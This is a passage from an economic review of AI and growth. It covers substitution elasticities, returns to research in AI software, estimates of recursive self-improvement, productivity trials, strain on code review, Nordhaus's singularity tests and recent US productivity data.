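Weak-link models depend on σ, the elasticity between tasks, which is harder to observe. When machines get cheaper, firms use more machine work on tasks they have already automated, by an amount that depends on σ, and they also automate more tasks. Estimates of ε capture both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ to justify their baseline of 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes a higher value, 0.61, from the GATE model and notes that calibrated models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour. If those estimates are upper limits on σ, values in this range are probably too high.

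The difference between these estimates is enough to change the long-run forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's shortcut, with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, growth becomes explosive once σ exceeds about 0.32. The corrected mean from Gechert and colleagues is just below that threshold and Young's whole range is above it, but both are upper limits, so they are compatible with a σ of 0.1. An estimate would have to be accurate to a few hundredths to show which side of the threshold the economy is on, and the 1.7% is also uncertain.

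Economists can also estimate σ from data on occupations, because people in different occupations do different tasks. Anders Humlum estimates an elasticity between occupations of about one half in Danish manufacturing firms, while Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel get a value well above 1 for the United States. An elasticity between occupations can exceed the elasticity between tasks. A family may replace a restaurant cook with a delivery driver and a frozen meal, but a surgical team can't replace the anaesthetist with a second surgeon. The weak-link argument is about cases like the surgical team, and many of them occur within a single job or project, which occupational data don't cover.

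The share of income paid to computers is also ambiguous evidence about σ. Its fall from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 fits a σ below 1. But computing was also getting cheaper in the late 1990s, when the share rose from around 3.7% to 4.3%, probably because firms were giving computers new tasks faster than the old ones were getting cheaper. Estimating σ from income shares therefore requires knowing how fast automation went, which Jones and Tonetti had to get from ChatGPT.

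Even a precise estimate of the elasticity might not hold for much cheaper machines. If a driver costs a haulage firm $60,000 a year and a self-driving system costs $500,000 a year, a 10% fall in the system's price changes nothing, and an economist studying the firm would measure an elasticity of zero. Once the price drops below $60,000, the firm replaces all its drivers. Similarly, in Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start to build robots at a certain point, but data from before that point would not show that it exists. The elasticity could also turn out lower at extreme prices, if firms had by then automated everything that machines can do.

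### Computing power and researchers

Automated AI research needs computers to run both the artificial researchers and their experiments. If experiments and thinking are complements, a fixed stock of computers limits progress no matter how many researchers run on it. In Davidson's example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the elasticity between computing power and research labour is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The weak-link formula gives 32 if each input accounts for half of research spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula allows only a doubling. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of this elasticity.

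Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, produced what they call a first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They assume that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power, so the elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to staff, which gives an estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

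They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, which have grown enormously. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have kept spending more on experiments relative to staff. Under this assumption, the same 27 observations give an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

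Both estimates are fragile. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate of zero badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 when they use only data since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the second moves the estimate from above 1 to below it.

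AI companies have raised computing power per employee by orders of magnitude, which would have made little sense if the existing staff could not use it. This is some indirect evidence against near-zero substitution between staff and raw computing power. The evidence is weaker if experiments have to grow with the models, because then much of the extra computing power went into making each experiment bigger.

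### Returns to research in the whole economy

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, which gives λ/β when both rates are steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues took this approach in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), measuring research effort as spending divided by researchers' wages. Their figures imply an r of about 1/3 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips. At these values, doubling research effort would eventually raise the economy's technology by 26% and the number of transistors on a chip 32-fold.

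Ekerdt and Wu (2023) object that new researchers in a growing field are less productive than existing ones, so effective research effort has grown more slowly than these data suggest. Allowing for this raises r for the whole economy to about 3/5. In the earlier model where machines do all research and part of production, with an elasticity of exactly 1 in production, the higher r lowers the capital exponent needed for explosive growth from two thirds to 0.4. That is slightly below capital's 42% share of American business income in 2023. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, by contrast, a higher r would hardly matter, because fitting the model to past growth would reduce the assumed effect of each idea in proportion.

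Both parts of the quotient are hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but could not construct a research series that covered all the technologies that contributed, including generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They published the cases in which they had most confidence, and these may not be typical. Research output is no easier to measure. Total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes any errors in the figures for economic output, labour and capital. One data set puts China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 at 3.6% a year, and another puts it at roughly zero.

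Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure does. Research effort and technology have both grown so smoothly that the data contain little information about how one responds to the other, so this result does not show that research has no effect.

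### Returns to research in AI software

AI software changes much faster than the economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort across several fields. The computing power needed to do the same job has halved roughly every 16 months in training image-recognition systems, every 8 months in training language models and, over a much shorter period, every 25 days in a system that plays the video game Dota. Forethought uses a halving time of six months for language models and puts r between 1 and 4. Among computer algorithms in general, close to half barely improved over several decades.

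The estimate of r depends heavily on how one measures efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates of efficiency growth and divides by the growth of staff at AI laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, to get an r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The table applies the same staff growth to each estimate separately and to Forethought's six-month doubling time.

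| Measure of efficiency progress | Growth a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's six-month doubling time | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on a science test, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
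| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on how much computing power was used. If most of the gain appeared because companies were training larger models, the higher figures overstate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of computers.

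Other estimates for AI software also fall around 1. Erdil and colleagues get 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program whose improvement is unusually well documented. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, get 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

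Paper counts leave out ideas borrowed from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers excludes the work that produced it. Counting only staff at AI companies leaves out university researchers. Ho and Whitfill suspect that correcting for academic work would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so a broader measure of effort would have doubled fewer times.

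But counting computing power as a research input lowers the estimates of r. Since 2022, OpenAI's stock of research computers has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives an r of about 0.96. Dividing the pooled efficiency estimate behind the earlier figure of 1.07 by the same combined input gives 0.8.

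These values still assume that all research inputs grow together. If AI supplies more researchers but the number of computers stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion depend on both parameters in this section.

| Elasticity between computing power and researchers | r needed for an explosion in software alone |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with computing two thirds of spending | Above 3 |
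| Below 1 | No value is enough while ideas get harder to find |

In the middle row, a 1% increase in researchers raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, so r has to be three times as large for an explosion. None of the central estimates above reaches 3. In the bottom row, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Their estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and about zero, correspond to the top and bottom rows. Knowing r exactly would therefore not be enough to tell whether software could take off without more computers.

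*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model and examines another bottleneck, the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. It measures progress on these tasks by combining METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test. Each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting estimate of capability returns, which also have to exceed 1, is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns would still be about 1.35 if tasks were perfect complements, so uncertainty about σ matters little here. The calculation assumes that the pattern in 96 test tasks extends to much longer ones, but choosing a research programme and pursuing it for a year may differ in more than length from fixing a program in an afternoon.

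### What the ratio leaves out

Two economies with the same r can respond very differently to a sudden supply of artificial researchers. Suppose research effort grows by 6% a year and technology by 2% in both, so r is 1/3. One has λ = 1 and β = 3, and the other has λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Research effort then jumps tenfold in both and resumes growing by 6% a year.

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.1, β = 0.3 |
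|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology just after the increase | 20% | 2.5% |
| Eventual gain in the level of technology | 2.15-fold | 2.15-fold |
| Years until half the gain (in proportional terms) | 5 | 106 |

The difference would determine whether automated research brought a boom within a decade or a slight improvement over a century. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods in which effort grew at different rates and, even without noise, at least four observations of the level of technology. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, which suggests a λ well below 1. But the studies it covered measured human researchers and often counted patents, whose number also changes when the law changes.

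A good fit at current growth rates is also weak evidence about how the idea equation would perform during an intelligence explosion. Economists devised the equation for an economy whose research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that such an explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. They also note that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time to finish.

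### Data that would narrow the ranges

The most useful data for estimating σ would be repeated records of who or what does each task, and at what cost, in the same firms over many years. A tariff or subsidy that changed the price of one kind of machine in some places but not others would provide a natural experiment. The response in the first months, before firms reorganise, would be close to σ, while the response after a decade would include automation. AI offers an unusually wide range of prices to study. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, roughly a tenfold fall each year, according to an informal analysis that Forethought cites.

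The elasticity between computing power and researchers is easier to test directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Another test is whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can use less computing power by experimenting on a small scale. Checking this at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. Companies could more easily publish how they divided their computing power between research and training each year, which would replace the weakest number in Whitfill and Wu's data. Export controls that restrict a laboratory's supply of chips but leave its staff in place might serve as a natural experiment, provided the laboratory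 reported its chips and staff.

For r in AI software, the priority is to measure how fast efficiency is growing in the newest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that knowing this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the conditions for an explosion hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Most of the relevant data are private. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Ratings for every category, updated every few months, would show directly how fast the human share of research is shrinking.

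Separating λ from β has always been difficult with human researchers, because nobody can double the number of scientists in a field overnight. A laboratory can double the number of AI researchers by running more copies of a system. It could give one research problem to 100 copies and an equivalent problem to 200, with the same computing power for each copy's experiments, and compare how far each group gets in a month.

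## Experiments and measurements of AI at work

Economists have run trials of AI on ordinary work, mostly in call centres, offices and software firms. A typical trial gives some workers an AI assistant and compares their speed with that of colleagues without one. To forecast the effect on a whole economy from such results, economists need a rule for adding up savings on separate tasks, and most use the same one.

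### From one task to the whole economy

In 1978, Charles Hulten proved that if firms already combine their inputs efficiently, a cost saving on one task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by that task's share of the economy times the saving. For example, if processing insurance claims costs 2% of GDP and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer inputs, so TFP rises by about 0.5%.

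The elasticity of substitution σ does not appear in the rule because it has almost no effect on the gain from small savings. When claims processing gets cheaper, firms move some spending between tasks, but the last dollar spent on each task was already worth the same, so a small move gains them almost nothing. It matters more when savings are large. If σ is below 1, a task's share of spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so the rule overstates the gain.

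The rule's error is usually modest. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which labour earns 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of labour's tasks, and firms use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks. Each use lowers the cost by 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. The rule gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%, and the exact solution is 2.9%. With the inputs of their extreme scenario, the rule gives about 15% and the full model gives 13.4%.

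GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to automation by buying more machines. In the scenario with the example's numbers, GDP ends up 8.3% higher. The gain is a one-off, so if it takes ten years to arrive, growth is faster during that decade and then returns to its old rate unless further savings follow.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the rule to the next ten years. Acemoglu took the share of work that AI could help with from a study that rated individual tasks. He took the fraction of that work worth automating from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often a machine would cost less than the worker it replaced. For the saving, he averaged the results of two experiments, one with customer-service agents (14%) and one with people doing writing tasks (40%). He also multiplied by labour's share of a task's cost, because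 AI saves only that part.

| Step | Acemoglu | Inputs that give Aghion and Bunel's median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Fraction of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Share of work affected (product of the two rows above) | 4.6% | 30% |
| Saving in labour cost on that work | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Overall cost saving (product of the two rows above) | 14.4% | 22.8% |
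| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the two experiments he used covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. He expects smaller savings on work where good answers can't be quickly told from bad ones.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence on its components differently. Their median estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, and the right-hand column shows one set of round numbers that produces it. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% saving per task with 40% raises his ten-year gain only from 0.66% to 1%, so the rest of the tenfold difference must come from how much work AI can affect and how much of that work is worth handing over.

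Their other method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as earlier technological revolutions did, which is 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. American growth always returned to its 2% trend after those revolutions, so this estimate better describes growth over a decade than a new long-run rate.

Others have put their own numbers into the same formula. *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, starts from Acemoglu's approach and estimates 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog post, compares Acemoglu's calculation with Anthropic's, which is based on how people use its Claude models and gives 0.7 to 1.8 points. The highest of these estimates is more than twenty times Acemoglu's.

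### Newer evidence on the inputs

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving has held up fairly well. Aghion and Bunel point out in *What AI means for growth and jobs* that productivity in the call-centre experiment rose by almost 14% in the first month but settled about 25% higher after three months. If Acemoglu's average of the call-centre and writing results used 25% instead of 14%, the saving would rise to about 33%. Korinek and colleagues use field trials and evidence from leading firms to estimate today's gain at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which is a saving of 26% to 36%.

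A separate estimate, based on Claude conversations, is that AI saves 80% of the time a task takes, or 1.6 in logarithms. The estimate probably leaves out much of the checking and correcting that happens after the conversation, and people choose to bring an assistant the tasks it is good at. By contrast, a 2025 trial by METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers.

The share of work affected has changed more. Korinek and colleagues use a measure of how much of each occupation's working time is spent on tasks for which people already use Claude heavily, with half weight for use that only assists a worker. In late 2025, the average was 14% across the economy and 22% in cognitive jobs. Acemoglu's 19.9% was meant to cover everything AI could help with, so it now looks low. Actual use of AI within these tasks is still limited. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI,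 and most of them used it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does 10% of the instances of these tasks.

With these inputs, Hulten's rule gives a gain so far of 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.25%, and 0.38% with the larger saving. That is already about two fifths to three fifths of what Acemoglu expected from a whole decade, but it is too small to stand out in national statistics. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

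### More code, but not many more products

AI has gone furthest in the software industry, where the time saved on a single task is a poor guide to the gain in output. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and their number grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

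The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the order to double output, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval. They also contained about 56% more code, so counting pull requests may understate how much code the company produced. The count is also weak evidence of how much of that code customers wanted.

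Other projects show the same strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research code from 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it comes from a few very active accounts. The review rate fell below 30% for operators of fleets of agents.

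Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. As a rough calculation, if the steps in producing a release follow one another and coding is now 2.8 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding used to take about 36% of the time. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to install it.

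This is an example, within one industry, of the weak-link argument from the theory sections. The 36% estimate could change if AI speeds up testing next, and the 180% may include code that was not worth writing. Still, the results show that using the gain in coding activity in Hulten's rule as a cost saving for the whole software industry would overstate the effect several times over.

### How much of AI research AI does

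AI's effect on AI research may matter more for long-run growth than its effect on office work, and AI companies have started to publish measurements of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all code themselves, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's report showing that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code.

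In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would require removing half of the work. The absence of a doubling is therefore about equally likely whether full automation is two years away or thirty, so it barely helps in choosing between them.

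The rise in the share is more informative, but it does not show where the share is heading. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will pass half in early 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. If it follows the S-shaped curve that describes the spread of many technologies, the same two figures imply that it will be above 90% by February 2027. If the remaining work is of a different kind, such as choosing which research programme to fund, the share could level off well below both projections.

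Spending is another sign, and it is harder to inflate because companies pay for it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. The figure was near zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. At the August rate, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in a working year. OpenAI's management evidently thinks the help is worth a great deal, but the chart does not show how much AI speeds up the company's research.

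### Tests by outsiders

The best independent evidence on research agents comes from a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR used it to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The volunteers' 82 improvements cut the training time 33-fold. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. It calls the estimate very uncertain.

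METR then gave six AI models the same task and a budget of up to $10,000. The models started from the 78th record, which people had already optimised heavily, and made only small improvements. This starting point makes the test harder than most benchmarks and closer to real research, where somebody has usually tried the obvious ideas.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, model this pattern by comparing an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that can reach only the lower branches of an apple tree. On a fresh tree, the robot picks many apples quickly and then stops. A laboratory that has just started using agents may therefore see a burst of progress that is a poor guide to the following year. A better AI model reaches higher branches, so further progress depends on how much each generation extends the robot's reach.

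Other tests give a mixed picture of what agents lack. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) found that human judges rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in choosing what to do and in carrying it out. Anthropic's own comparison suggests that AI's research decisions are improving. Its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models Anthropic released in 2025.

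### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors brought this evidence together in September 2026, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

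loop strength = r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained per unit of efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Past models' scores rose by about 6.5 points whenever computing power grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the researchers assume that better algorithms act like more computing power. If a one-point gain raises research effort by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. That adds 6.5 × 0.15, or roughly one more point, so the cycle of better models and more research just sustains itself. If the increase in research effort is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

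To estimate the gain per point, the economists start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point. The table repeats the calculation for the lower gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

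| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | r needed for the loop to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |

A loop strength of 0.56 is still large. Every point gained from outside inputs, such as new chips, eventually leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.31 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. But these gains eventually stop if the outside inputs stop growing. The last column matters because a few of the published estimates of r for AI software, discussed in the previous section, reach 1.8. At that value, the loop is already at its threshold under the most generous reading of the data.

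The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It also covers only staff, who are one input to research. If staff account for a third of research spending and computers for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, quadrupling staff productivity raises total research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point. The loop would then have about a fifth of the strength it needs.

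Their framework allows a second check, based on spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effort gained per index point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. For that gain to reach 0.15, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could have started from almost nothing. The check is also loose because the factor comes from a 2023 study of much older models.

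The conclusion that the loop is too weak applies to an average over the past year and a half, and the gain per point was almost certainly rising over that period. The calibration also holds the number of computers fixed, so it leaves out the economic feedback loop, which would add to the total.

AI may, however, improve only some parts of a training run. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further progress on that process alone cannot raise this above 2 times. Progress could also stay narrow, so that AI gets very good at optimising code without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

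Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 9% and 15% is weak evidence about the next few years, but it is reasonable evidence that no such acceleration had begun by mid-2026.

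### Future systems and the last tasks

Trials can test only existing systems, which are usually out of date by the time the results appear. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low forecasts of AI's effect on GDP are based only on the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4. A forecaster can raise the inputs to allow for better models, but the forecast then depends on the assumed improvement rather than on the trial. For example, Korinek and colleagues assume in their extreme scenario that the gain per task reaches 0.80 by 2030, which no experiment on today's assistants can confirm or refute.

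Hulten's rule also omits any effect of AI beyond making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the most important channels. It gives the example of research, where wider use of computing-heavy methods might double productivity growth. That figure is speculative, but the objection is sound because a formula for a one-off saving cannot capture a change in the growth rate of ideas.

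The rule fails most clearly when AI automates every task. Under the largest numbers anyone has proposed, AI does every task that people do now and saves 80% of the cost. With labour at 60% of income, the rule then gives a 2.6-fold rise in TFP, treating full automation like any other case. In the weak-link models, full automation removes the ceiling on output. The results differ because the rule values each task at its present share of spending, while the last human tasks would be worth far more once everything else was nearly free.

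Trials cannot fill this gap because they measure AI on tasks it can already do, at firms where people do the rest. A call centre with faster staff still has managers, and a software company with three times as many pull requests still has people who decide what to release. The closest evidence researchers can observe is a complete project that AI agents finish without human help, such as a research paper that other specialists accept or a product that finds customers. Each success would show that agents can do every task in such a project, though only for a project of that size and field.

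## National accounts and financial markets

Trials measure AI's effect on individual tasks and firms. Faster growth in the whole economy would appear in the national accounts, the official statistics of what a country produces and earns. If investors expected it, it would appear earlier in bond and share prices. So far neither the accounts nor these prices show a clear sign of an acceleration, but this is evidence against a coming acceleration only if they would already have changed ahead of it.

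### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017; journal version 2021) asks which statistics would reveal an approaching singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. He divides the economy's inputs into information capital (computers and software) and everything else, which he treats as labour.

In his numerical example, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, which makes them gross substitutes. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives nearly all income, but wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80.

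Nordhaus used this model to derive tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Around 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
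| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Up, mostly through intellectual property such as software; the share of computer equipment fell recently | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would seem to make more output from the same inputs, and their measured TFP would grow faster.

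Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. At the recent rate of 0.47 points a year, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. More recent data barely change the estimate for capital's overall share. The labour share was 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, a record low at the time according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which leaves 46.2% for capital. At the same rate, capital's share would reach 80% in about 72 years, in the late 2090s.

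Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly, as those of information goods do. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, the share spent on the categories with the fastest-falling prices shrank slightly, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Taken together, six information categories, including telephones and internet services, had falling prices and rising shares, but he found no consistent pattern among them. Even if spending had shifted towards goods with fast-falling prices, this would have implied only faster growth, because in his model a singularity has to come from production.

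### What the tests can miss

These tests check for one route to a singularity, in which capital becomes a gross substitute for labour. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, tasks remain complements, but income still becomes infinite, with capital's share of it little more than a third. An economy on that path would fail Nordhaus's first test and eventually his third, although its productivity growth would still rise.

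The tests can also give false positives. Building data centres raises information capital and the ratio of capital to output as soon as the buildings are finished, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for them. An investment bubble would therefore pass the fourth and fifth tests for a few years.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators, with fixed rules for judging whether each one shows evidence of a takeoff and how strong that evidence is. The lab uses several indicators to avoid relying too much on any one, and it cautions that they are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that explosive growth is coming.

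### The American economy in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, US statisticians cut their estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Output kept growing at a healthy pace, so output per worker must have risen faster than the earlier figures implied. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks firms are moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

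One year is weak evidence of a new trend. Suppose productivity growth typically strays from its trend by 1.3 percentage points in a given year. Growth of 2.7% in one year is then about 1.65 times as likely if the trend has risen to 2.7% as if it is still 1.4%. Four such years in a row would be about seven times as likely under the higher trend. Quarterly figures vary even more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, though productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. By the second quarter of 2026 the annual rate was 1.4%.

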